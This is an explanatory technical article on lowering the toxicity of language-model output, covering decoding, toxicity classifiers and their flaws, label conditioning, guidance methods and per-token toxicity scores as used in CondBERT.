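# Penalising vocabulary tokens by toxicity when a language model generates text

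## How a language model chooses a word, and how toxicity is measured

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. It learns from text that people wrote, some of it abusive, so it can produce abuse even when it is instructed to be polite. One remedy is to score each piece of text the model can produce by how strongly it is associated with abusive writing, then lower the probability of the high-scoring pieces at each step of generation.

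In *Text Detoxification using Large Pre-trained Neural Models*, Dale, Voronov and colleagues (2021) tested programs that rewrite abusive comments politely. One of their test sentences began "this whole article is" and ended in a word somewhat stronger than "crap". The opening sounds like a complaint, and online complaints often end rudely, so a model that has learned from them will assign a high probability to a rude word here. An instruction to be polite may not be enough to prevent this. Dale and colleagues found that a model given a class label, a signal telling it to write non-toxic text, still often predicted toxic words.

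### From raw scores to a chosen word

The pieces that a model reads and predicts are called tokens. A common word is usually one token, and a rarer word splits into several. The vocabulary is the fixed list of all tokens that the model can produce, usually tens or hundreds of thousands of them. For the position it has to fill, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. As Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, explain, a function called softmax then turns the logits $u$ into probabilities that add up to one:

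$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

Suppose the vocabulary held only three tokens, "crap", "wrong" and "incomplete", and the model gave them logits of 2, 1 and 0 after "this whole article is". The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Only the gaps between logits affect the probabilities, so adding 5 to all three would change nothing. A gap of 1 always makes the token with the higher logit about 2.7 times as probable as the other.

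Models differ in which words they use to compute the logits. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, works from left to right. It predicts each token from the tokens before it, adds the chosen token to the text, and repeats. BERT, from Google, is a masked language model. It fills a gap using the words on both sides, so it is well suited to replacing one word in a finished sentence. In "this whole article is ___ and so is its stupid author", GPT-2 would fill the gap using only the first four words. BERT would also use the insult to the author, so it would probably favour a rude word more strongly.

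The last step is to choose a token, which researchers call decoding. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "crap". Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it would choose "crap" in about two drafts out of three. Developers often divide the logits by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. A temperature of 0.5 would double the gaps between the logits in the example and raise the probability of "crap" from 0.67 to 0.87.

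A real vocabulary contains so many improbable tokens that plain sampling picks one of them fairly often and spoils the sentence. Top-k sampling therefore keeps only the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities. Nucleus sampling, which *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to more than a chosen share p. *What Do You Get When You Cross Beam Search with Nucleus Sampling?* (2021) points out that the size of this set varies with the model's certainty, whereas top-k always keeps the same number of tokens. Both methods select tokens by probability, regardless of toxicity. With p = 0.9, nucleus sampling would keep "crap" and "wrong" in the example, which together reach 0.91, and discard "incomplete", the mildest of the three.

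Beam search looks for a probable sentence instead of a probable next token. It extends several partial sentences in parallel and keeps the best few at each step. It suits translation and rewriting, where the input limits the possible outputs, but in open-ended writing it tends to produce bland, repetitive text. Dale and colleagues used beam search with ten parallel candidates for one of their rewriting programs.

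### What counts as toxic

Jigsaw, a unit of Google, has largely set the meaning of "toxic" in this research. In 2017 it launched the Perspective API, an online service that takes a piece of text from a developer and returns scores between 0 and 1. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" of the kind that tends to drive somebody out of a discussion. Other scores cover insults, threats, profanity, attacks on identity and sexually explicit text.

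The definition makes toxicity depend on readers' reactions, which vary. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, cite an experiment in which people spent less time on social media after toxic posts were removed from their feeds, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that such posts make people leave. They also object that Perspective's only input is a short text. A jibe between friends therefore gets the same score as the same words aimed at a stranger.

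Researchers disagree about what the score means. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, read it as the probability that a text is toxic, because Jigsaw calibrates it, and they called a text toxic when its score reached 0.5. Hartmann and colleagues reply that Jigsaw calibrated the score on a collection in which half the comments were toxic, a higher share than in any real forum. The objection seems right. If one comment in twenty is toxic, and the comments otherwise resemble Jigsaw's, then a score of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of about 5%, and a score of 0.9 to only about 32%. This matters less for ranking two systems on the same texts than for estimating how much toxic text a system produces.

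Jigsaw also supplied most of the training data for everybody else, by releasing large sets of labelled comments for three public competitions between 2018 and 2020. The first set contains comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. TensorFlow's dataset catalogue lists 159,571 of them for training, each labelled toxic or not by a majority of its raters. For the 2019 competition Jigsaw used Civil Comments, an archive of readers' comments from about 50 English-language news sites, and TensorFlow hosts this set too. Raters could choose between "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" and "not toxic", according to *unbiased toxic roberta*, Hanu's documentation of a widely used open classifier. Dale and colleagues merged the English parts of all three sets, around 2 million examples, and trained two classifiers on separate halves. They used one to choose among a program's drafts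 and the other to grade the results.

Classifiers that learn from such comments rely heavily on single words. Hanu and two colleagues at Unitary, a content-moderation company, built a set of these classifiers called Detoxify. In Scientific American's *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content*, they report that their classifier rates "I am tired of writing this stupid essay" as 99.7% toxic, though nobody would leave a discussion over that sentence. Without "stupid", the figure is 0.05%. A method that suppresses particular words therefore has an advantage when such a classifier scores its output, because removing the word is nearly all it takes to get a low score.

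### The end of Perspective, and its replacements

Perspective is still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December as its last day of service. Jigsaw stopped taking new requests for access in February and offers no help with moving to another tool. Researchers still used Perspective this year, for instance to grade seven language models in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026).

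No single tool has replaced Perspective. Some evaluators use Detoxify or OpenAI's free moderation service. Others use "guard" models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, which anyone can download and which take a written definition of harmful content along with the text. General-purpose language models also serve as judges. *TriEval* (2026) used one to grade answers as 0, 0.5 or 1, from harmless to extremely toxic. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026), a study of abuse among players of romance games, used GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 alongside Perspective and OpenAI's service. Hartmann and colleagues criticise all the ready-made classifiers. Detoxify inherits Jigsaw's notion of toxicity, OpenAI can change the model behind its service at any time, and whoever writes a guard model's prompt sets the definition. They recommend human labels where possible, or open classifiers with fixed versions,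 and have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text so that later researchers can still make comparisons.

Perspective never had fixed versions, and Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time, often without telling users. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored the prompts that Gehman and colleagues had scored in 2020, about 100,000 sentence openings from the web. The number scoring above 0.5 fell by almost half, from 21,744 to 11,676, although the text had not changed. When they rescored the output of 37 language models on a public leaderboard, 24 positions in the ranking changed. Toxicity figures from different papers are therefore comparable only if somebody has scored both sets of text with the same version.

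### Grading a rewritten sentence

A program that rewrites a rude sentence has to remove the rudeness, keep the meaning, and produce decent English. Failures on the article sentence show why one measure is not enough. One program that Dale and colleagues tested returned "this whole article is compelling", which is polite and grammatical but reverses the verdict. Another returned "this whole article is substantially", which is polite but ungrammatical and loses the original meaning.

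Dale and colleagues measured each requirement separately:

- Style accuracy is the share of rewritten sentences that a toxicity classifier judges non-toxic.
- Content similarity compares the original and the rewrite by turning each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning (an embedding) and measuring how close the two lists are.
- Fluency comes from a classifier that learned to tell acceptable English sentences from unacceptable ones.

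They then multiplied the three results for each sentence and averaged the products over all N sentences, which gives the joint score J:

$$J = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{style}_i \times \text{similarity}_i \times \text{fluency}_i$$

Multiplying the scores for each sentence and then averaging the products is stricter than multiplying the average scores. Suppose a program makes one sentence polite but loses its meaning entirely, and leaves another as rude as it was, and both outputs are fluent. Style and similarity each average 0.5, so the product of the averages is 0.25. J is zero, which is right because neither output is a success.

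Dale and colleagues also compared the automatic scores with human grades. Three programs rewrote 200 sentences, and five annotators with degrees in the field graded the rewrites 0, 0.5 or 1, with three annotators grading each rewrite. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each automatic score and the human grades, which is 1 if the two put the sentences in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The last column gives the agreement among the annotators (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

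| Human grade | Automatic score | Correlation with human grades | Agreement among annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | Toxicity classifier, confidence | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| Style | Toxicity classifier, yes or no | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Content | Embedding similarity | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Content | Word overlap with the original (BLEU) | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Fluency | Acceptability classifier | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Fluency | Perplexity under GPT-2 | 0.45 | 0.52 |

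These correlations are moderate at best, and the one for content is weak. J uses the yes-or-no verdict for style accuracy, so the relevant correlation is 0.51, not 0.59. Part of the shortfall comes from disagreement among the trained annotators, since no formula can closely match people who cannot agree on whether a rewrite keeps the meaning.

In a companion experiment, Dale and colleagues used the same kind of scoring on Yelp reviews that programs and human writers had rewritten from negative to positive or the reverse. The human rewrites got 0.81 for style, lower than six of the seven programs, and one program beat them on J by 0.515 to 0.445. A gap of a few hundredths between two good systems may therefore reflect the classifier more than the systems, though a gap of 0.2 or 0.3 is harder to explain that way, especially when human graders find it too.

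### Grading open-ended text

When a model continues a prompt freely, it has no original sentence to stay close to, and researchers usually measure how toxic the output can get. The usual measures follow Gehman and colleagues, who gave a model the opening of a sentence, drew 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens by nucleus sampling with p = 0.9, and scored each continuation with Perspective. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores for each prompt, averaged over all prompts. The probability of toxicity is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more.

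Both measures describe a bad case, which readers can easily mistake for a typical one. If each of a model's continuations independently had a 3% chance of being toxic, its probability of toxicity would be 53% over 25 continuations but 26% over 10. Results are comparable only if they use the same number of continuations.

Taking a maximum also makes the measure prone to false alarms, because the highest of 25 scores is quite likely to be one where the classifier erred upwards. Perspective also seems less reliable on machine-written text, the only kind it grades here. When Gehman and colleagues judged 100 human-written documents themselves, their judgements correlated with its scores at 0.83; for 100 texts by GPT-2, the correlation was 0.65. Retraining Perspective also changes the results. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same text from one detoxification method and got an expected maximum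 toxicity of 0.236, compared with 0.332 published only months earlier.

None of this would expose a model that avoids insults by writing gibberish, so researchers usually report perplexity as well. It measures how unlikely a text is to a reference language model:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

Here N is the number of tokens, and $p$ is the probability that the reference model assigns to each token based on the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. More fluent text generally has lower perplexity, but dull and repetitive text can also score low because each repetition is easy to predict.

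Perplexity is biased against detoxification. Suppose the reference model gives the three words in the earlier example the same probabilities as before, including 0.67 for "crap" and 0.09 for "incomplete". Then "this whole article is incomplete" has a higher perplexity than the rude version, although it is good English. Choosing a word that the context made unlikely raises perplexity even if the text stays fluent, so a higher perplexity alone does not show a loss of fluency.

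## Why the surrounding words can outweigh a class label

A model predicts the next word from both its class label and the words already in the text. When those words make an insult likely, the label has to be strong enough to reverse the prediction.

### How a label enters a model

The simplest method puts the label in front of the text. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, trained a left-to-right model with 1.63 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) on 140 gigabytes of text. Each training sequence began with a control code, a token that names the kind of text, such as "Wikipedia", "Reviews", "Horror" or "Legal". No one had to label the texts by hand, because a web address or forum name already shows where a text comes from.

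Training adjusts the parameters to lower a quantity called the loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the token that really came next. Keskar and colleagues kept the usual loss and added the code $c$ to what the model can see:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, c)$$

Here $x_i$ is the token at position $i$, and $x_{<i}$ is all the tokens before it. No term in the formula rewards the model for following the code, so the model learns to use the code only as far as it helps predict the next token.

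A class label can be enough to steer the text. Given the opening "My neighbor is", CTRL with the "Relationships" code wrote "My neighbor is a jerk and I don't know what to do". With the "Legal" code, it wrote about a neighbour who was threatening to sue over the use of a swimming pool. But those three opening words are neutral and leave a lot open, so the code determined most of what followed.

BERT has another natural place for a label. It represents each token by adding up three embeddings: one for the token itself, one for its position, and a "segment" embedding that marks whether the token belongs to the first or the second of two sentences. Wu, Lv and colleagues (2018), in *Conditional BERT Contextual Augmentation*, replaced the segment embedding with a label embedding, which puts the label into every position of the sentence. They then hid one or two words in each labelled sentence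 and trained the model to restore them from the remaining words and the label $y$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{hidden}} \log p(t_i \mid \text{remaining words}, y)$$

"Conditional BERT Contextual Augmentation" gives BERT a sentence's class label in order to produce extra training sentences for classifiers. Ordinary BERT might fill the gap in "this actor is ___" with "boring" even if the sentence came from a favourable review, and the label was meant to prevent that. In another example, deliberately reversing the label changed "one of the worst films of the summer" to "one of the best films of the summer", even though the sentence opens with "there's no disguising this as", which suits a complaint better than praise. So a label can override a context that mildly conflicts with it, although a few examples cannot show how often. Dale and colleagues built one of their rewriting programs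 on this design.

The form of the label seems to matter less than whether the model has already learned its meaning. *Data Augmentation using Pre-trained Transformer Models* (2020) compared label embeddings with ordinary label words placed before the sentence, and the two performed about equally on three datasets. Both converged in fewer than 8 passes through the training data. Labels added as new tokens needed more than 100, because BERT had to learn their meaning from a small dataset.

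### Splitting the prediction into two factors

Bayes' rule separates the influence of the context from that of the label. Write $x$ for the context, $c$ for the label and $w$ for a candidate word:

$$p(w \mid x, c) = \frac{p(w \mid x)\; p(c \mid x, w)}{p(c \mid x)} \;\propto\; p(w \mid x)\; p(c \mid x, w)$$

The denominator does not depend on the word, so it drops out when candidates compete. The first factor is the prediction from the context alone. The second is the probability that a text with this context and this word would carry the label. For two candidates the factors become ratios:

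$$\frac{p(\text{rude} \mid x, c)}{p(\text{neutral} \mid x, c)} = \frac{p(\text{rude} \mid x)}{p(\text{neutral} \mid x)} \times \frac{p(c \mid x, \text{rude})}{p(c \mid x, \text{neutral})}$$

Suppose again that the text so far is "this whole article is", but that this context makes "crap" 20 times as probable as "wrong". Suppose also that five in six of the texts that continue with "wrong" are labelled "non-toxic", against one in six of those that continue with "crap". Conditioning on that label divides the odds of "crap" over "wrong" by 5, so "crap" is still 20 × 1/5 = 4 times as probable. If these were the only two candidates, a model that followed the label perfectly would write "crap" 80% of the time.

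In logits, the context favours the insult by 3.0 (the natural logarithm of 20) and the label reduces that lead by 1.6 (the logarithm of 5), so the insult stays ahead by 1.4. With the milder context of the earlier example, where "crap" was only 2.7 times as probable as "wrong", the same label would have made "wrong" the more probable word. No fixed label strength therefore guarantees polite output, because a context can favour the impolite word by a larger factor.

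A trained network only approximates the rule, which holds exactly for the texts themselves. Keskar and colleagues applied the rule in reverse to see which sources CTRL associates with a sentence, scoring each source's control code by how probable it makes the sentence. For "Global warming is a lie", the top three included a forum for simple explanations. Adding a full stop replaced that forum with one about conspiracy theories. If a full stop can change the association between text and label that much, the label's factor for a single word is probably a rough estimate too.

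### Why the label's factor is often small

During training, a label lowers the loss only by supplying information that the context lacks. It can add no more information about the rest of a text than the uncertainty about the label that remains once the model has read the context. This limit is 1 bit if the context leaves "toxic" and "non-toxic" equally likely, but only about 0.08 bits if the context already makes "toxic" 99% certain. The 0.08 bits is an average over such texts and is spread over all the tokens still to come. By comparison, a model with a perplexity of 13 has a loss of about 3.7 bits on every token. Training therefore does little to teach the model the label's effect in texts that are already plainly toxic. It also provides few contrasting examples, because only one such text in a hundred carries the label "non-toxic".

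The limit is a mathematical result, but it is a conjecture that it explains how toxicity labels behave. The closest measurement comes from artificial languages. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained small models on strings generated from 32 related grammars. For some models, half of the training strings carried labels identifying the grammar; the others were trained without labels. The researchers then tested whether a simple classifier could identify the grammar from a model's internal state. After 5 tokens, the classifier did no better than chance on models trained with detailed labels. After 50 or 100 tokens, it identified the grammar accurately, nearly as well as it did for models trained without labels. A long enough context therefore provides the information that the label would have given.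 An insult probably reveals a comment's tone in far fewer than 50 tokens, though the study didn't test this.

Higuchi and colleagues also found that labels lowered the loss when present at test time, so they carry usable information. The models trained with labels came to depend on them. With only 5 tokens of context and no label, the model trained with the fullest labels never completed a string grammatically, while the model trained without labels did so 81% of the time. That dependence would be desirable in a polite-writing system, which always supplies the label.

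Experiments on real sentences give a rougher indication. Wu and colleagues judged each gap-filling model by how much its sentences helped a separate classifier. With an earlier model by Kobayashi, adding the label to the context raised the classifier's average accuracy over six datasets from 78.0% to 78.2%. Accuracy was 79.0% with ordinary BERT and 79.6% with a version that used labels, but that version had also received extra training on the same sentences. The gains could be this small because the label only weakly affects which words the model chooses. They could also be small because the program hid words at random and most words suit either label.

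Errors in the labels weaken them further. Suppose raters call a text toxic whenever it contains an insult, but get one text in six wrong. A text with no other insults is then labelled "non-toxic" five times in six with "wrong" in the gap and one time in six with "crap", which gives the example's ratio of 5 to 1. If raters erred on only one text in twenty, the ratio would be 19 to 1, still just below the context's 20 to 1. Researchers have measured disagreement among raters many times, but its effect on the strength of a label is inferred from this arithmetic.

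A context that is already toxic creates a different problem, because it contradicts the "non-toxic" label. If the sentence is extended to "this whole article is ___ and so is its stupid author", the same rule for raters makes the text toxic whichever word fills the gap, so only a mistake can give it the label "non-toxic". Mistakes are equally likely for both words, so the label's ratio falls from 5:1 to 1:1 and the context alone determines the words' relative probabilities. Real raters are less mechanical, and if a second insult makes them more certain that a text is toxic, the ratio falls only part of the way. This account is conjecture, but it would explain why Dale and colleagues kept getting toxic words from a model with a "non-toxic" label, since the sentences they wanted to clean were already toxic.

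### Toxic openings and what follows them

In *From Chaos to Cure* (2026), Shang, Cheng and colleagues measured how strongly a toxic context affects a model's output by changing the rude words in a prompt while keeping its meaning. A classifier trained on Jigsaw's comments located toxic stretches of one to three tokens, and ChatGPT rewrote them, in one example changing "dumb" to "silly". The rewritten prompt had to score at most 0.2 for toxicity and at least 0.8 for similarity to the original. GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, then continued both versions, and the researchers concluded from the toxicity of its output that a safe opening is essential for reducing toxicity. Toxicity can build up as a model generates text from left to right, because each rude word it writes becomes context for the next word.

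They also ran four models on 10,000 random openings and the 5,000 most toxic from the collection by Gehman and colleagues. Each model generated the usual 25 continuations per opening.

| Model | Expected maximum toxicity, random openings | Expected maximum toxicity, most toxic openings | Probability of toxicity, random openings | Probability of toxicity, most toxic openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
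| GPT-2 XL | 0.563 | 0.806 | 0.584 | 0.921 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.571 | 0.854 | 0.594 | 0.961 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.644 | 0.893 | 0.688 | 0.981 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.589 | 0.871 | 0.621 | 0.972 |

Each model produced at least one toxic continuation for more than 90% of the most toxic openings. The two sets of openings probably differ in subject as well as rudeness, so the table overstates the effect of the rude words alone. The rewriting experiment isolates that effect better. All four models date from 2019 to 2023, so the figures may not apply to current chatbots.

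The opening still affected toxicity after Shang and colleagues added a small model they had trained to revise the larger model's output. The training data were pairs of original and cleaned openings with their continuations. With the small model, GPT-2 XL's expected maximum toxicity fell to 0.235 on random openings and 0.354 on toxic ones, and the gap between the two sets halved from 0.24 to 0.12. The result also depended on how the training openings were cleaned. When the researchers used ChatGPT alone instead of their own procedure for finding and editing toxic words, the figure on random openings was 0.313 rather than 0.235.

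The results show that context strongly influences what a model generates. They don't show how well a good class label would counteract that influence, because none of these models had one.

### Labels throughout pretraining

Labels seem to have much more influence when a model is trained with them from the beginning. Wu and colleagues added their label embeddings during fine-tuning, a shorter stage that uses less data and follows pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large general collection of text. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used labels during pretraining itself. They pretrained a model of 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on 3.3 billion tokens. They scored every sentence with Detoxify and put a "good" or "bad" token in front of it according to the score. To generate text, they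 started the model with the "good" token.

Korbak and colleagues drew 4,096 samples without any prompt and averaged the toxicity scores. The ordinary model scored 0.0141 and the labelled one 0.0011, about thirteen times lower. The labelled model was also slightly better at predicting the last word of a passage, so the labels had not damaged its general ability. A model trained normally on half of the data, or on 90% of it, and given labels only for the remainder ended up clearly more toxic than the model that had labels throughout.

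Korbak and colleagues used Detoxify both to assign the labels and to score the results, which favours the method because the model had learned to avoid text that Detoxify rates as toxic. Samples generated without a prompt are also the easiest test, since no earlier text competes with the label. The researchers tested hostile contexts too, using another language model to write prompts meant to provoke offensive replies and to build on the most successful ones over ten rounds. The labelled model stayed less toxic than the ordinary model, by up to a factor of ten. This is the best evidence that a label can still work in a hostile context. But the labelled model's toxicity rose from round to round with no sign of levelling off, as the search kept finding worse contexts.

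Labelling each sentence worked substantially better than labelling whole documents, which may account for much of the method's success. A document's label is wrong for many of its sentences, so sentence labels contain fewer errors. Sentence labels also create examples that document labels lack, in which a polite sentence marked with a "good" token follows a rude one. A model can learn from these that the label overrides the preceding tone. This second explanation is a guess, and Korbak and colleagues did not test it.

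A label can reduce toxic output without mentioning toxicity. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the web address of each document's source before its text for the first 90% of pretraining, then removed the addresses for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. Their main model had 1.6 billion parameters and trained on 160 billion tokens. To test toxicity, they again drew 4,096 samples and graded them with Detoxify. Prompting the model with "en.wikipedia.org" made toxic output several times less likely than giving it no prompt. The same address also reduced toxicity in an ordinary model trained without address labels, but by less.

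Here too the context was empty apart from the label. A web address also changes the subject of the text as well as its tone, since encyclopedia articles rarely contain complaints about someone's writing. Part of the drop in toxicity likely comes from this change of subject, which does not help a program that must rewrite a particular complaint. The address still affects the model's behaviour after real prompts. When Gao and colleagues put the address of a trivia site before general-knowledge questions, the model answered 60.9% of them correctly, compared with 53.6% when they used the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts.

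A third approach has the model predict the label. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) inserts a special tag at 5% of positions in unsafe passages during pretraining. During generation, a variant of beam search drops any partial sentence after which the model gives the tag a high probability. The search therefore uses the model's own estimate of the probability that the text carries the label, which is the second factor in Bayes' rule.

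In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested when to introduce safety measures in 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 600 billion tokens. The tag-based search gave the safest output when the measures were in place from the start. With ordinary top-k sampling, the safest models right after pretraining were those trained only on safe text for the first 20% or 60% of pretraining. So the advantage of an early start depends on whether the decoding method uses the tag. The experiment measured compliance with harmful requests and introduced the tag together with rewritten texts and examples of refusals, so it is only indirect evidence about insults.

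### Amplifying a label during generation

A developer who cannot repeat the pretraining can still strengthen a label at the moment of choosing a word, by raising its factor to a power $\omega$:

$$p(w \mid x, c) \;\propto\; p(w \mid x)\; p(c \mid x, w)^{\omega}$$

With $\omega = 1$ this is the ordinary Bayes' rule. With $\omega = 2$ the label's ratio of 5 to 1 becomes 25 to 1, which exceeds the context's 20 to 1, so "wrong" is favoured by 5 to 4. With $\omega = 3$ it is favoured by about 6 to 1.

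The method needs an estimate of $p(c \mid x, w)$. Wingate, Shoeybi and Sorensen (2022), in *Prompt Compression and Contrastive Conditioning for Controllability and Toxicity Reduction*, obtained one from the language model itself by running it under two opposite conditions. One run has a collection of kind sentences in front of the text ("Everyone loves kittens" is among them). The other has about 900 tokens of abuse. The estimate for a word is its probability in the polite run divided by the sum of its probabilities in both runs:

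$$p(c \mid x, w) = \frac{p(w \mid \text{polite}, x)}{p(w \mid \text{polite}, x) + p(w \mid \text{abusive}, x)}$$

If "crap" has a probability of 0.06 after the polite sentences and 0.34 after the abusive ones, its estimate is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.34) = 0.15. If "wrong" has probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01, its estimate is 0.75, five times as high. A third run, without either set of sentences, gives $p(w \mid x)$. GeDi, an earlier method, gets its contrast from separately trained models.

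Wingate and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-2 on 2,000 of the openings collected by Gehman and colleagues, half of them toxic. Unlike in the samples without prompts, the context in many of these cases pushed the model towards toxic text. Toxicity fell as $\omega$ rose, and at the highest setting the method was competitive with the best decoding method of the time. The text generally became less fluent as toxicity fell, as measured by perplexity under a larger model. Toxicity never reached zero, and the effect was weaker on larger models, though nobody had systematically explained why.

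They also compressed the long collections of sentences into a few artificial tokens, whose embeddings they trained to have the same effect on the model's predictions. A single such token often reduced toxicity more than the full 900 tokens of abuse. They suggest that heavy compression keeps the general quality of toxicity and discards the particulars. If so, a very short label can still work well, provided that it is used as a contrast.

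Classifier-free guidance applies the same idea with one condition and no explicit opposite. Researchers developed it for image generators, and Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, carried it over to language models. The model runs once with the condition $c$ and once without it, and the method multiplies the difference by a strength $\gamma$:

$$\log \hat{p}(w \mid x, c) = \log p(w \mid x) + \gamma\,\big(\log p(w \mid x, c) - \log p(w \mid x)\big)$$

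By Bayes' rule, the difference in brackets is the logarithm of the label's factor plus a constant that is the same for every word. So $\gamma$ weights the label's factor as $\omega$ does, and $\gamma = 1$ is ordinary conditioning. Running the model twice roughly doubles the computation.

In one demonstration, a chatbot received an instruction to answer enthusiastically and a question about a political data scandal. It replied in the flat tone of a news report, which suited the subject but not the instruction. With $\gamma = 5$ it began "Oh my goodness! What a scandal!" In a blind comparison, 71 people cast 611 votes on answers written under various style instructions. The second run in this test used the chatbot's default instruction instead of none. At $\gamma = 3$, voters judged that the amplified version followed the instruction better 75% of the time, with no loss of relevance to the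 question. Relevance declined from $\gamma = 4$. Programming got worse at a lower setting. At $\gamma = 2$, a model with 2 billion parameters solved 16.5% of tasks at the first attempt, down from 19.5%.

The human comparison tested whether the model followed instructions about style, so it is evidence about labels in general and applies to toxicity only by analogy. It does show that a model can register a condition and still fail to act on it, because amplification can only strengthen a preference the model already has. For the same reason, amplification cannot help where a toxic context has reduced the label's ratio to 1 to 1. Raising that ratio to any power leaves it at 1 to 1, and "crap" keeps its full advantage of 20 to 1.

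## Giving every token in the vocabulary a toxicity score

A token's own toxicity score can still be informative when a toxic context has made the class label uninformative. A fixed table holds one score per token, so "crap" has the same score after "this whole article is" as after a string of insults. A program can subtract a multiple of that score from the token's logit.

### Counting uses in toxic and neutral text

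The simplest method needs two collections of text of equal size, one toxic and one neutral. For each word, a program counts the uses $a$ in the toxic collection and $b$ in the neutral one, and computes the smoothed log-odds:

$$s = \ln\frac{a+1}{b+1}$$

Adding 1 to each count keeps the score finite when a word never occurs in one of the collections. If "stupid" occurs 90 times in the toxic text and 10 times in the neutral text, its score is ln(91/11) = 2.11. If "article" occurs 50 times in each, its score is 0. If "you" occurs 60 times in the toxic text and 40 times in the neutral text, it scores 0.40 although it is harmless, because people who insult somebody tend to address them.

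Political scientists had a similar problem when they looked for words typical of one party. In *Fightin' Words*, Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008) compared Democratic and Republican speeches on abortion in the US Senate. When they subtracted one party's word frequencies from the other's, common words such as "to", "the" and "you" dominated the results. They argue against deleting such words in advance because that would also remove "her", which almost certainly has political content in that debate.

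Taking a ratio instead of a difference shifts the problem to rare words, according to *Distinguishing words*, part of the documentation for the text-analysis program topica. A word that occurs only twice in the toxic text and never in the neutral text scores ln 3 = 1.10, nearly three times as much as "you". Monroe and colleagues recommend shrinkage, which pulls a score towards zero when little data supports it. Their method can also rank words by $z$, the score divided by its standard error, which here is roughly $\sqrt{1/(a+1) + 1/(b+1)}$.

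| Word | Toxic uses | Neutral uses | Log-odds | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stupid" | 90 | 10 | 2.11 | 6.6 |
| "article" | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| "you" | 60 | 40 | 0.40 | 2.0 |
| "you", in a collection 1,000 times larger | 60,000 | 40,000 | 0.41 | 63 |
| A rare word | 2 | 0 | 1.10 | 0.95 |

The z-scores keep the rare word from ranking too high, but they would make bad penalties. With enough text, even a small difference produces a large z-score, which is why "you" gets 63. A penalty should depend on the size of the difference, so shrunken log-odds work better.

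### Weights from a classifier

Counting treats each word separately. A bag-of-words logistic regression weighs all the words of a sentence together, ignoring their order. It takes in sentences with toxic or neutral labels and estimates the probability that a sentence is toxic as

$$P(\text{toxic}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_0 + \sum_w n_w \theta_w)}}$$

where $n_w$ is the number of times word $w$ occurs in the sentence. Training chooses the weights $\theta_w$ that best fit the labels, and these weights are the scores. A weight of 2 means that each use of the word multiplies the odds of toxicity by about 7.4.

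The advantage over counting shows up with words that keep bad company. Take 750 toxic and 750 neutral sentences, with the same counts as before and no word used twice in a sentence:

| Sentences | Toxic | Neutral |
|---|---|---|
| With "stupid" and "you" | 27 | 3 |
| With "stupid" only | 63 | 7 |
| With "you" only | 33 | 37 |
| With neither | 627 | 703 |

"You" still occurs in 60 toxic and 40 neutral sentences. But whether or not a sentence contains "you", the odds that it is toxic are 9 to 1 if it contains "stupid" and 0.89 to 1 if it doesn't. A regression on these two words therefore gives "you" a weight of exactly 0 and "stupid" a weight of 2.31. In practice the results are less tidy, because most software also shrinks the weights, and words that nearly always occur together split the weight between them.

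### How CondBERT's table was made

Dale and colleagues built CondBERT on BERT with label embeddings, but the published descriptions don't make clear where its table of toxicity scores came from. For their English paper, they used regression weights to find the toxic words in a sentence. They also calculated a toxicity score for each token in BERT's vocabulary, but don't explain how. *Methods for Detoxification of Texts for the Russian Language* (Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues, 2021) reports that the regression weights also supplied the token scores in a Russian version.

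The code that Dale and colleagues published for the English program does something else. It splits 135,390 toxic and 135,390 neutral sentences into BERT tokens and counts each token in both sets, starting every count at 1. For each token it saves the toxic share, $r = (a+1)/(a+b+2)$, in a file called token_toxicities. On loading the file, the program turns the shares into log-odds and replaces negative values with 0:

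$$s = \max\!\left(0,\ \ln\frac{r}{1-r}\right) = \max\!\left(0,\ \ln\frac{a+1}{b+1}\right)$$

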